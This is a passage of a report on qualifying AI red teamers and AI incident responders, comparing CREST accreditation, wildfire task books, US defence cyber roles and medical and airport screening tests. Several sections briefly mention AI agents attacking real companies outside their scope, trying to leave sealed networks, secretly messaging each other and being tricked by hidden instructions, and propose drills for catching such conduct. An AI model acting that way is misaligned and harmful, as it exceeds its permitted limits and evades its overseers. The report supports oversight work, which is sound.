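In July 2026 CREST launched an accreditation for companies that use AI as a tool in their tests, and in August it launched another for companies that test AI systems.

CREST announced its AI requirements on 28 July (Simpson, 2026). They add a section on responsible AI use to CREST's general standard for companies and an annex on AI to its penetration testing standard. CREST says the annex ensures that testers use AI in a controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way. In CREST's own research, 69% of penetration testing providers already used AI, so the requirements could affect much of the industry.

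The July accreditation is optional. CREST can enforce it through its existing complaints and disciplinary process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. The first ten companies have since received it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports.

The August accreditation is closer to AI red teaming. It covers tests of the whole system around a model, including its instructions, data sources, memory, software tools and any other systems its output affects (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). This scope is sensible, since the worst failures of 2026 involved a network connection and a package service as well as the models. A company must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for both together.

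For the August accreditation, CREST assesses the competence of a company's testers, as well as the company's methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. But neither Tarre nor IoT Insider mentions an examination, a minimum number of years or a retest for individual testers. In *Introducing the new CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard*, King (2025) writes that the section on people in CREST's existing penetration testing standard emphasises technical expertise and continuous learning. King's employer helped to develop that standard.

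A company can generally get CREST accreditation without employing anyone who holds a CREST qualification. According to *Our Accreditation Standards*, CREST judges individuals on their skills, experience or any qualifications they have, and wants each team to have enough competent people. This flexibility helps in a new field, where a gifted tester may have no certificate, but it also means customers learn less about who will do the work than they do under CHECK, where the NCSC registers each tester by name.

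A laboratory that hires an accredited company should still ask who will run the test and what that person has done before. CREST emails its published standards to anyone who fills in a short form, so the laboratory can also check what the accreditation requires.

### Standards and certificates for individuals

BSI's *ISO/IEC 19896-2:2026*, an international standard published on 16 January 2026, sets minimum knowledge and skills for individuals, but only in a narrow field. It covers people who check products against ISO/IEC 19790, the standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software components that encrypt data and protect the keys.

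The standard covers both testers, who examine the product, and validators, who check the testers' work for the scheme that issues the certificate. Setting requirements for both is a good idea for AI laboratories, where the person who reviews a red team's report may know less than the person who wrote it. The rest of the standard is harder to apply to AI red teaming, because a cryptographic tester works through a written list of requirements and knows when it is finished, and there is no complete list of the ways in which a model could be dangerous.

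Commercial training providers also sell certificates in AI security and AI red teaming to individuals. Certificates with similar names can have very different examinations, so an employer should compare the format, length, entry requirements and expiry date. The two certificates below are invented to show how much these details matter.

| | Certificate A | Certificate B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 60 multiple-choice questions | Attacks on three unfamiliar AI systems, followed by a written report |
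| Length | One hour | Two days |
| Entry requirements | None | A practical penetration testing certificate |
| Expiry | Never | After one year |
| What a pass shows | The holder knew the terms and common attacks on the day | The holder recently found and explained flaws in systems they had not seen before |

Certificate A could be a reasonable requirement for a manager who reads red-team reports, but it would be weak grounds for letting someone test a dangerous model alone. Certificate B is much better evidence that someone can do that work, though its value depends on how the exam is marked. If candidates can pass by finding any three of ten flaws, a holder may reliably miss the other seven.

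No published study seems to show that people with an AI security certificate or a CHECK title find more flaws than similar people without one. A simple comparison wouldn't show whether the qualification made the difference, because people who pay for one may already be more experienced or more motivated. A better study would match testers by experience and give them all the same systems, with planted flaws so that the researchers could count the misses. It could also test people before and after a course, and compare them with a group still waiting to take it.

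### What a good security tester may not know

CREST's August accreditation mainly covers how an attacker could exploit an AI system, for example by tricking a bank's chatbot into revealing another customer's balance. A test for dangerous capabilities measures what the model could help an attacker do to somebody else. A model can do well on either test and badly on the other, so a very secure chatbot could still give excellent advice on attacking a power station.

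Elicitation is the largest gap. A good penetration tester can tell whether a model's attack on a server works, but may not know how to draw out the model's full capabilities when the attack fails. CHECK and the EU rules don't examine this skill, and the public accounts of CREST's August accreditation don't mention it.

These standards also leave out biology. The EU's list of skills for testers runs from writing attack software to physical break-ins and deceiving staff, and CHECK's disciplines are infrastructure and web applications. If Ines asked a model how to grow a dangerous bacterium, she could probably get past its refusals, but she couldn't tell whether the answer would work in a laboratory, contained an error that would make it fail, or merely repeated a textbook. A confident but wrong answer might alarm her more than a short and accurate one. The same problem arises in chemistry and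 nuclear physics.

Penetration testers also rely on tools that mostly act only as directed. CHECK companies must describe their tools to the customer and show that the tools are safe and come from trusted sources. An AI agent, however, may choose its own targets, as the models in Anthropic's tests did when they attacked real companies. A tester who has carefully kept to agreed scopes for years may have no experience of keeping a tool within them.

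Few people will have all these skills, but a laboratory can assemble a team that does. CHECK requires each team to have the right mix of expertise for the system it is testing. For a biology test, a laboratory could pair a microbiologist with a specialist in elicitation and put an operator in charge of containment. The leader may not be the team's best hacker, because the laboratory should choose someone who can judge whether the combined work supports a clean report.

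## Emergency and cyber incident responders

Incident responders, unlike penetration testers, can't choose when their work happens, and many will face the worst kind of incident at most once in their careers. American wildland firefighters and emergency managers have worked for decades on how to qualify people for such events. Their main tool is the position task book, a list of tasks that a trainee must perform in front of an evaluator, who signs off on each one.

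### Sorting incidents by complexity

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sorts incidents into five types, from Type 5, the simplest, to Type 1, the most complex. A Type 5 wildfire needs two to six firefighters and no written plan, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *Indicators of Incident Complexity*. A Type 1 incident usually involves more than 1,000 people, according to the State of Indiana's *Incident Complexity*. FEMA's *National Incident Management System Guideline for the National Qualification System* (2017) lists considerations other than size, such as the threat to life, political sensitivity, the weather and the number of jurisdictions involved.

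Jobs follow the same scale, so a Type 3 incident commander has met the minimum criteria for running a Type 3 incident. Commanders also have to notice when an incident is becoming more complex than they are qualified to handle. An AI laboratory could use a similar scale. An agent's failed attempt to leave a sealed network might be a Type 5 incident, while a group of agents inside another company's systems would rank as far more serious. Such a scale might have given OpenAI's on-call staff a reason to pass the alert of 27 June to someone more senior.

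FEMA's National Qualification System sets minimum standards for emergency jobs, so that a county can borrow a commander from another state and know roughly how qualified that person is. The system is voluntary outside the federal government, although FEMA planned to make it a condition of one preparedness grant starting in fiscal year 2022, according to the West Virginia Emergency Management Division's *National Qualification System (NQS)*. FEMA's "certification" is usually an employer's decision that someone is qualified for a position, so it depends less on an outside examination than Ines's certificate does.

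FEMA treats performance as the main test. Courses and examinations still matter, but FEMA argues that watching people do the job gives more confidence in how they will do it later.

### From Type 4 to Type 3

The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), which the main American firefighting agencies belong to, sets the standards for wildfire commanders. Its *Incident Commander Type 3* gives two routes for moving up from Type 4 to Type 3. The shorter one requires satisfactory performance as a Type 4 commander and as a task force leader, who directs a mixed group of crews and vehicles.

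NWCG's *Incident Commander Type 3 (ICT3)* also requires her to take four courses, covering fire behaviour calculations, advanced incident command, fires that outlast the first response, and safety. She must refresh the safety training every year and meet the highest fitness standard.

Ruth's agency then gives her a task book. She may start on it before she finishes the courses, but she can't qualify until she has completed both. The Type 3 commander's book (NWCG, 2009) contains 49 tasks, and each counts only if she performs it in the setting specified by the code beside it. Thirty-five require an incident or event run under the Incident Command System, the standard American structure for managing emergencies. Eight, such as choosing the right tactics, require a wildfire. Five can be done anywhere, including a classroom, and the last has the code for a rare event.

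NWCG requires each evaluator to hold the qualification or be Ruth's supervisor. The final evaluator, who recommends her once she has completed every task, must hold the qualification. An official at her agency then checks the book and decides whether she qualifies, which NWCG calls a subjective decision. Under FEMA's system, a review board usually examines the evidence before that decision.

The book expires three years after her agency issues it, but her first recorded evaluation extends the deadline to three years from the date of that evaluation. If the book expires before she finishes it, she needs a new one, although the official may count some of her earlier work.

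Once she qualifies, Ruth must do the job, or one of several related jobs, at least once every five years. For air operations, dispatch and tree felling, the limit is three years. Under FEMA's system, someone whose qualification lapses becomes a trainee again. This is a good rule for AI laboratories, but their limit would need to be much shorter than five years.

NWCG has been replacing its older task books since 2024. In the new format, evaluators rate every task on every assignment as below, at or above the standard, or record that the trainee had no opportunity to perform it, and they must explain any rating below the standard in writing. A final evaluator can therefore see, for example, that a trainee struggled with a task twice before getting it right, which a single set of initials would not show.

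Even so, the quality of a task book depends on the people who sign it. Payne, Abler and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied how FEMA uses the system for its own staff. In *Identifying Gaps and Areas for Improvement in the FEMA Qualification System*, they suggest that review boards consider combining numerical ratings, and that specialists in each field might review candidates. They also advise FEMA to find out how often managers request people by name instead of letting its software choose. Frequent requests could mean that managers don't trust the qualifications, or that they prefer people they know.

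### Practising for rare events

Some emergencies, such as aircraft crashes, happen too rarely for trainee firefighters to be tested during a real one. For these, the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) has the evaluator interview the trainee and judge whether they could do the task in a real situation. An interview can expose a trainee who doesn't know the procedure, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would notice the emergency, because the evaluator has already mentioned it in the question.

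Almost every serious AI incident is a rare event, so a task book that assessed rare events by interview would consist largely of interviews. Simulation is a better choice. NWCG's new task books have a code for simulations, which must realistically mimic the task. FEMA also lets organisations accept exercises for some tasks if the exercises reproduce the conditions of a real incident.

Much of the evidence that simulation training works comes from medicine. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook et al., 2011) combined 609 studies of 35,226 trainees who had practised on mannequins, virtual patients and similar equipment. Compared with no training, simulation improved knowledge by 1.20 standard deviations, which would put the average trainee ahead of about 88% of untrained people. The effect on patients was smaller, at 0.50 standard deviations, which would put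 the average trainee ahead of about 69% of untrained people, and was based on only 32 studies.

These numbers probably overstate the benefit of simulation. Only 137 of the studies were randomised, while 405 tested a single group before and after training, so some of the improvement could have come from other causes. Comparing simulation with no training also can't show that it works better than a good lecture. Many medical simulations teach a known procedure, such as inserting a tube. The evidence therefore supports drilling AI responders on fixed steps, such as shutting down every copy of a model, more than it supports drilling them on judging whether an odd alert matters.

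Drills on judgment still seem worthwhile because they give quick feedback, but they must include false alarms. A trainee who stops every run will pass every exercise in which the danger is real, but would also stop harmless runs on the job. If half the alarms are false, the same trainee will get half of the exercises wrong.

### Cyber responders in the Defense Department

The US Defense Department runs a larger qualification scheme for its cyber staff, known as 8140 after the policy's number. It divides the work into roles that grew out of the NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, a government vocabulary that gives employers common terms for the tasks, knowledge and skills in cyber jobs. NICE doesn't qualify anyone to do a job, but the department adds requirements for each role at up to three levels of proficiency.

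The first two columns of this table summarise the levels in the programme's manual (DoD, 2023). The third illustrates them for role 531, the cyber defense incident responder.

| Level | What the person can do | Example for an incident responder |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Handle routine situations with frequent, specific guidance | Follow a checklist to disconnect an infected laptop |
| Intermediate | Handle unusual and sometimes complicated situations with occasional guidance | Trace an intruder through several servers and propose how to shut them out |
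| Advanced | Handle complex, unstructured situations with little or no guidance, and guide others | Lead the response to an attack that nobody has seen before |

A level doesn't depend on rank, so a young sergeant could be advanced and a colonel basic.

Suppose Luis, a civilian, starts as an intermediate responder on 1 March. He has nine months, until 1 December, to show he has the required knowledge through an approved degree, course or certificate. He has until the following 1 March to qualify on the job, normally after a period of supervised work. Assessors may use a simulated environment. Until he qualifies, he must work under the direct supervision of someone already qualified. If he misses a deadline without a waiver, his employer must remove him from the role. Once qualified, he needs at least 20 hours of professional development a year.

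The on-the-job assessment matters more than the certificate because it has to cover everything relevant. An approved course or certificate has to cover only 70% of the role's core content, so Luis could pass one without studying some important tasks. But contractors need to complete only the knowledge part of the assessment unless their contract requires more. That would be a serious gap at an AI laboratory, given what went wrong between Anthropic and its contractor Irregular. The 20 hours are also a weak test of whether someone's knowledge is current, because attending seminars or publishing an article can count towards them.

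The department has found it easier to count certificates than to assess people at work. Existing cybersecurity staff had until February 2025 to meet the knowledge requirements and until February 2026 to qualify on the job, according to Learning Tree's *Your Path to Cyber Workforce Excellence*. *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026) shows that in March 2026, after both deadlines, the department still planned to publish its guide and software for on-the-job qualification. The first report on this qualification asked only whether each person was qualified, yes or no. The department has also had difficulty matching certificates to roles. It retired an AI tool in July 2025 and turned to human specialists to decide which proficiency level each certificate fits.

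Isnor lists five roles with AI in the title:

- AI and machine learning specialist
- AI test and evaluation specialist
- AI risk and ethics specialist
- AI adoption specialist
- AI innovation leader

Their deadline for the knowledge requirements is 15 February 2028. Red team specialists, who attack computer networks, have their own role, but AI incident responders do not. If an AI agent broke out of a military test, someone like Luis, whose role is designed for ordinary cyberattacks, would probably have to respond.

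### Who can switch off the AI

Many organisations that use AI don't seem to have worked out how to stop it. ISACA, an association for IT audit, security and governance professionals, surveyed 681 of them in Europe for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. According to SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026), 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident. Only 21% said it could do so within half an hour, the limit OpenAI now sets for its own staff.

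The worldwide results are similar. ISACA (2026) reported that 56% of more than 3,400 respondents did not know how quickly they could stop a system, while 32% believed they could do it within an hour. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed.

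The poll measures what respondents know, not what their organisations can do. An auditor may not know how to stop a chatbot that an engineer at the same organisation could switch off in a minute. Respondents who said half an hour may also be wrong, particularly if they have never tried. The sample covers organisations that use AI in general, so it provides little evidence about the laboratories that build the most dangerous models. ISACA also sells training and certificates, which gives it an interest in finding a skills gap.

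One of those certificates is Advanced in AI Risk, which is open to people who already hold one of 25 other qualifications. It covers governance, risk over an AI system's lifetime, and the management of risk programmes, according to Sims in *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk certification for practitioners*. This could help a manager decide who should be responsible for shutting down a system, but the certificate doesn't appear to test whether anyone can carry out the shutdown.

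ISACA advises organisations to decide who owns each system, who may halt it and under what conditions, what to use instead, and when to escalate, and then to test the procedure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 guidance on cyber incidents includes lawyers, press officers and senior leaders in the response as well as technical staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two exercises on AI incidents with companies in 2024, then published a playbook on sharing information about them. This guidance helps organisations decide who should take part in a response, but it does not specify how skilled those people must be.

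### What an AI responder needs to know

An AI responder needs most of Luis's skills, because an agent that steals a password leaves many of the same traces as a human thief. The incidents of 2026 suggest several more:

- **Working out what to stop.** Disconnecting one computer may do nothing if the same model is running on a thousand others, so the responder has to find every copy.
- **Saving enough to repeat the event.** Server logs are not sufficient. The responder also needs the exact version of the model, its instructions, its stored notes and the tools it could use. Since a model may act differently each time, investigators may have to rerun the episode many times.
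- **Finding the source of the behaviour.** An outsider may have tricked the model with hidden instructions, the test may have been impossible, or training may have taught the model to cheat. Each calls for a different remedy, and a new password fixes none of them.
- **Reading a model's reasoning sceptically.** The responder should check what the model wrote against network records and the results of reruns.
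- **Looking for cooperation between agents.** Ten harmless-looking runs may be parts of one attack if the agents can leave messages for each other.
- **Judging a restart.** The responder has to look for routes that the agent hasn't used yet.

The responder also has to know when to call a specialist, such as a microbiologist.

### Six lines from a task book

The example lines below are for an AI incident lead, the person who directs the response. No laboratory or official body has adopted them. The first time limit follows OpenAI's rule, and the others are suggestions. "Simulation" means an exercise whose answer the evaluator knows, and "live" means real work under supervision.

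| Task | Setting | The evaluator signs if the trainee |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess an alert | Simulation, with four real and four false alarms in random order | Pauses all four dangerous runs within 30 minutes, and clears at least three of the false alarms with evidence from outside the model's own reasoning |
| 2. Stop a model everywhere | Simulation on a copy of the laboratory's systems | Finds and stops every copy within an hour, including one that is missing from the official list |
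| 3. Preserve the evidence | Live | Saves a record from which a colleague can rerun the episode without asking for anything else |
| 4. Find hidden cooperation | Simulation, with logs from 20 runs | Identifies all the runs that exchanged messages, and the service they used |
| 5. Warn an outside victim | Simulation, with an actor as the victim's security chief | Makes contact within an hour of finding the link, and separates what is known from what is a guess |
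| 6. Decide on a restart | Simulation, with one route still open and a manager pressing to resume | Finds the open route, refuses the restart and writes down what would have to change |

Task 1 is still quite easy to pass by luck if trainees can retake it. A trainee who guesses on every alert has a 1 in 16 chance of pausing all four dangerous runs and a 5 in 16 chance of clearing at least three of the four false alarms. The chance of doing both is about 2% on a single attempt, but about 18% at least once in ten attempts. The laboratory should therefore record failed attempts, as NWCG's new task books do, and change the exercises for each attempt.

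Most of these tasks use simulation because real incidents are too rare, and too dangerous to leave to a trainee. Task 3 is an exception because laboratories run tests constantly and many odd but harmless results are worth preserving, so trainees can practise on real cases.

When a qualification is new, nobody yet holds it and can evaluate others for it. When NWCG creates a position, the plan for introducing it must either name the first people who qualify or set criteria for choosing them. FEMA allows a review board to recognise earlier experience, usually for a year after the board's process begins. It also lets organisations bring people straight into some supervisory posts, but advises against this above Type 3.

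A laboratory could start with the people who handled the incidents of 2026. Almost nobody else has their experience, but some of them misread the early warnings. They should therefore also complete the simulations, using exercises written by someone outside their team, before they sign off on anyone else's qualifications.

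## Medical screeners and airport X-ray screeners

Radiologists who read screening mammograms and officers who watch airport X-ray screens spend most of their working day looking at images with nothing to find. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of bags with a real threat well below 1%. A screener who misses a target passes the image as normal and moves on.

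Some misses are found years later, when a patient has cancer and someone re-examines her earlier images. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* covers 1,225 such women. Radiologists judged that the previous screening had missed the cancer in 22% of them and saw minimal signs in another 32%. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes a Polish audit of 374 false-negative cervical smears from women who later had invasive cancer. Experts judged 54.6% of those smears abnormal.

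Hindsight probably inflates such figures. The mammogram reviewers knew that every woman had cancer. The Polish auditors mixed in 830 other slides that screening had passed as normal, and the experts called 24% of those abnormal too. Feedback of this kind also arrives too late to teach a screener much, so both fields set their standards by counting how much work people do, testing them on cases with known answers, or inserting false targets into their real work.

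### 960 mammograms in two years

When the US Food and Drug Administration proposed rules for mammogram readers, there was no national standard or continuing competency test for the work, according to the Federal Register (1996). The agency relied on training and experience instead, as the current rules in eCFR's *Quality standards* still do.

A newly qualified doctor who wants to read mammograms needs a state medical licence, either a recognised board certificate or three months of formal training, and 60 hours of education in mammography. The doctor must also read at least 240 examinations under supervision in the six months before qualifying to read mammograms. After two years, the doctor must show that they have read at least 960 examinations in the past 24 months, including any that a colleague also read. A doctor who falls short must make up the difference under supervision, up to a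 maximum of 240 examinations, before working alone again. For example, a doctor who has read 900 must read another 60, while one who has read 500 must read 240.

Like the experience rules for bank testers, this minimum keeps out people with little practice. But if all of Meera's 960 examinations were routine screening, they would include only three or four cancers. If there were four, a reader who detects 70% of cancers would still find them all 24% of the time. The count is therefore good evidence that Meera has had plenty of practice with healthy breasts, but almost no evidence of how many cancers she misses.

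Research on whether readers who see more mammograms are more accurate has given mixed results. Busy readers more consistently raise fewer false alarms, but the link with missed cancers is weaker and varies between studies. Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, since hospitals may give more work to readers who were already good. Britain's breast screening programme has long expected each reader to read about 5,000 mammograms a year, roughly ten times the American minimum. At North American cancer rates, even that many would include only 15 to 20 cancers.

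### A test for people who read cervical smears

The United States instead requires regular tests of everyone who reads cervical smears. Congress ordered the tests in 1988, a year after The Wall Street Journal reported that overworked and poorly trained laboratory staff were missing cancers. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* gives the rules, which were still in force in August 2026.

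Everyone who reads smears must take a yearly test, examining ten glass slides within two hours and scoring at least 90%. Someone who fails takes another ten-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain the person and have a colleague re-examine their slides until they pass a 20-slide test. Anyone who fails that test must stop reading smears until they have completed at least 35 hours of further education and then passed another 20-slide test.

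Each answer earns points according to how serious a mistake would be for the patient. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations* sets these points for cytotechnologists, the laboratory staff who screen the slides first.

| Correct answer | Answers "unsatisfactory" | Answers "normal" | Answers "low-grade" | Answers "high-grade or cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory slide | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
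| Normal | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Low-grade lesion | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| High-grade lesion or cancer | 0 | −5 | 10 | 10 |

Someone who marks a cancer slide as normal and gets the other nine slides right scores 85 and fails. Pathologists, the doctors who make the final diagnosis, are scored more strictly because they lose points for confusing low-grade and high-grade lesions.

### What ten items can show

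A simpler test makes the statistics easier to follow. Suppose it has ten images, each with a target, and a candidate must find at least nine. If the candidate finds each target with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of finding exactly *k* of *n* targets comes from the binomial formula:

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* targets the candidate finds. There are ten ways to miss exactly one target and one way to miss none, so the chance of passing is 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰. For a screener who detects 70% of targets, this is 0.121 + 0.028, or about 15%. For one who detects 95%, it is 0.315 + 0.599, or about 91%.

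About one weak screener in seven therefore passes on the first attempt, and 28% pass within two attempts. A longer test with the same 90% pass mark separates weak screeners from stronger ones much better.

| Targets the screener detects | Passes with 9 of 10 | Passes with 18 of 20 | Passes with 36 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 38% | 21% | 8% |
| 90% | 74% | 68% | 63% |
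| 95% | 91% | 92% | 95% |

Lengthening the test cannot solve the problem for someone whose true detection rate is exactly 90%, the pass mark, because they will often score just below it by chance.

An employer may prefer to ask how many targets a candidate must find in a row to show that they detect at least 80%. A candidate who detects exactly 80% finds all *n* with probability 0.8ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%, so *n* must be at least log 0.05 / log 0.8, which is 13.4. The candidate therefore has to find 14 out of 14, which someone who detects 80% or less would do at most 4.4% of the time.

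To show at least 90% detection, the same calculation gives 28.4, so the candidate must find 29 out of 29 targets. If the employer allows one miss, the tests need 22 and 46 items. Many good candidates would fail these tests. A screener who detects 95% of targets would find 14 out of 14 only 49% of the time, and 29 out of 29 only 23% of the time.

### The quarrel over ten slides

The government published the rules for the smear-reading test in 1992, but until 2005 only Maryland ran the test. A national programme needed an estimated 26,000 slides with verified diagnoses, and no contractor offered to collect them, according to *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009) by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of the test.

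New York, which had run its own test for decades, told the government's advisers in 2006 that a ten-slide test could not distinguish competent readers from incompetent ones. It argued that passing a bad reader is worse than failing a good one, because the good reader will probably pass the retest, while the bad one will keep reading patients' slides until the next test. It suggested an initial test of 40 to 60 slides, then retests every five to ten years.

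Short tests are also easier to game. Each set must contain at least one slide from each of the four categories, so a candidate who has seen nine slides and no high-grade lesion can guess that the tenth shows one.

*Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (Birdsong, Howell and colleagues, 2006) sets out the objections of six professional societies. Their strongest complaint was that three pathologists had to agree on each slide's diagnosis, but nobody had to check how ordinary readers did on the slide before it counted. In a workshop, 92% and 94% of readers gave the expected answer on two low-grade slides, but only 67% did on a third. Including one slide like the third in the simplified ten-item test would cut the chance of passing from 91% to 83% for a screener who is normally right on 95% of slides, which about doubles the failure rate.

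The societies also saw no evidence that reading skills fade within a year, and proposed testing every five years. New York's data gave them some support, because failure rates there did not tend to rise when it moved from yearly tests to one every two years. However, the societies' members had to take the test, so they had an interest in less demanding testing.

Their proposal to test whole laboratories is less convincing. They pointed out that readers often consult colleagues about difficult slides, but a reader asks for help only after noticing something odd. Maryland's individual tests also found higher failure rates in some groups, such as pathologists who worked without cytotechnologists, which a score for the whole laboratory would probably have hidden.

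The best evidence on whether the test predicts real performance is a government-funded study that CMS describes. Researchers rescreened 500 past cases for each of 85 readers and found that the results correlated moderately with the readers' scores on both a glass-slide test and a computer test. A ten-slide test is so imprecise that it would weaken the correlation even with a perfect measure of skill, and three pathologists had not confirmed the answers to the 42,500 rescreened cases. The result supports using the test as evidence of a reader's skill, but not as the only evidence.

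The House of Representatives voted in 2008 to replace the yearly ten-slide test with an education programme, but the Senate did not act. In 2009 CMS proposed a 20-slide test every two years, with each slide tried out on working readers first and no automatic failure for a single missed cancer, but the yearly test remains in force 17 years later.

### Choosing the pass mark

How demanding a 90% pass mark is depends on how hard the test items are. The Angoff method, named after the American test specialist William Angoff, takes this difficulty into account. Each expert on a panel imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that this candidate would get each item right. The sum of an expert's estimates is the score they expect the candidate to get, and the average of these scores across the panel becomes the pass mark.

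Here is an invented example with three X-ray images and three experts.

| Image | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pistol lying flat | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Knife seen edge-on | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Explosive hidden among electronics | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Expected score out of 3 | 2.15 | 1.80 | 2.20 | 2.05 |

The pass mark is 2.05 out of 3, or about 68%. Nobody can score 2.05, so a real test needs many more items. With 60 images in the same mix, the pass mark would be 41.

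The method gives the panel a systematic way to set a lower pass mark for a harder test. Its weakness is that experts have to guess how often a barely competent person misses something, and in these jobs they have seldom seen the misses. Expert B expects much less than the other two. The organisers can show the panel how real screeners did on the images in a trial and then let the experts revise their estimates.

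An airport also can't tell from an Angoff mark whether the result is safe enough. The barely competent officer in the example misses 60% of hidden explosives and could still pass by finding all the pistols and most of the knives. An authority that can't accept this has to set a separate minimum for explosives. The smear-reading test similarly fails anyone who calls a cancer normal.

### Britain's test sets

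British mammogram readers take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that sends them sets of difficult past cases with known outcomes. A typical set has 60 cases, and readers normally complete two sets a year. Each reader receives a confidential report that compares their answers with those of experts and other readers. The organisers look for readers who score well below the rest, so that those readers can get help.

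The sets are much more useful for learning than a count of past readings, because readers soon find out which cancers they missed. The sets also contain far more cancers than a normal week's work. But comparing readers with their colleagues can't reveal a blind spot they all share.

Studies comparing readers' scores on mammogram test sets with their clinical records have found weak to moderate links. Clinical records are a poor measure of accuracy because they leave out cancers that nobody has found yet. Britain partly addresses this by routinely having two readers examine each mammogram, which lets each reader learn about some of the cancers that only the other noticed.

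### Why people miss rare targets

Even a long, well-designed test may overstate how well people do at work, because targets are much more common in test sets than in real work. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured this effect in the laboratory with volunteers who searched artificial baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

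Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe looked for the same effect in a hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). They took 100 old mammograms, half showing cancer, gave them fictitious names and added them to the normal work of 14 experienced radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. Even with these cases, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the mammograms showed cancer.

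| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital had missed, so those cancers were visible to someone who expected to see them. The laboratory also differed from the hospital in that its radiologists knew they were in an experiment and a different mix of people read the cases. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the hospital's higher miss rate, because people should, if anything, try harder for a real patient.

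Researchers disagree about why screeners miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people may give up searching sooner, or demand stronger evidence before they flag something. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that their attention drifts. The cause matters for training, because teaching people what tumours look like won't help if they end the search too early or lose attention.

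The effect is also hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but only one worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. They interrupted the work with short bursts of images in which targets were common and told people afterwards whether they were right. This also increased false alarms.

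### False threats on the X-ray screen

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. An officer who spots the false threat learns at once that it was a test. Supervisors track each officer's results, and anyone whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training. Security agencies have obvious reasons not to publish the exact standard, so outsiders can't easily judge it.

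This comes closer than any other method to measuring how many threats an officer misses, because it tests the officer during normal work, when they are tired, distracted or under pressure from a queue. It can also supply enough cases to estimate the miss rate. If an officer sees 100 false threats in a month and finds 80, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points.

The false threats may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment, students looked for either a T or an O and improved most on whichever letter the extra displays showed more often. Further tests suggested that the benefit came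 from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback.

Airport images are far more complicated than letters, but the result suggests that an airport that inserts mostly images of pistols could make its officers better at finding pistols but not much better at finding a new kind of bomb. Its monthly scores could still look excellent. The airport therefore needs to keep changing the images and include types that officers have not seen before.

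Projected images also test only part of the job. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure seems to come from undercover tests at American checkpoints in 2015, in which agents carried mock weapons and explosives, some of them on their bodies. An officer who scores well on projected images might still search a passenger badly.

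Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use planted cases as a routine audit, and an AI laboratory could plant flaws for its testers in much the same way. The hospital has to keep the invented patients out of real records and stop the system from calling them in for treatment. At the pace of the 2013 study, each radiologist would take about three years to see 14 planted cancers, the fewest that can show 80% detection.

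*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. However, double screening takes more staff time and doesn't directly measure either person's miss rate.

### Scoring false alarms as well

As with drills for incident responders, a test that counts only misses would pass an officer who stops every bag. The smear test avoids this by also deducting points for false alarms. Suppose a set has one unsatisfactory slide, five normal ones, two low-grade lesions and two high-grade ones. A cytotechnologist who answers "high-grade" every time earns 5 + 25 + 20 + 20 points, or 70%, and fails.

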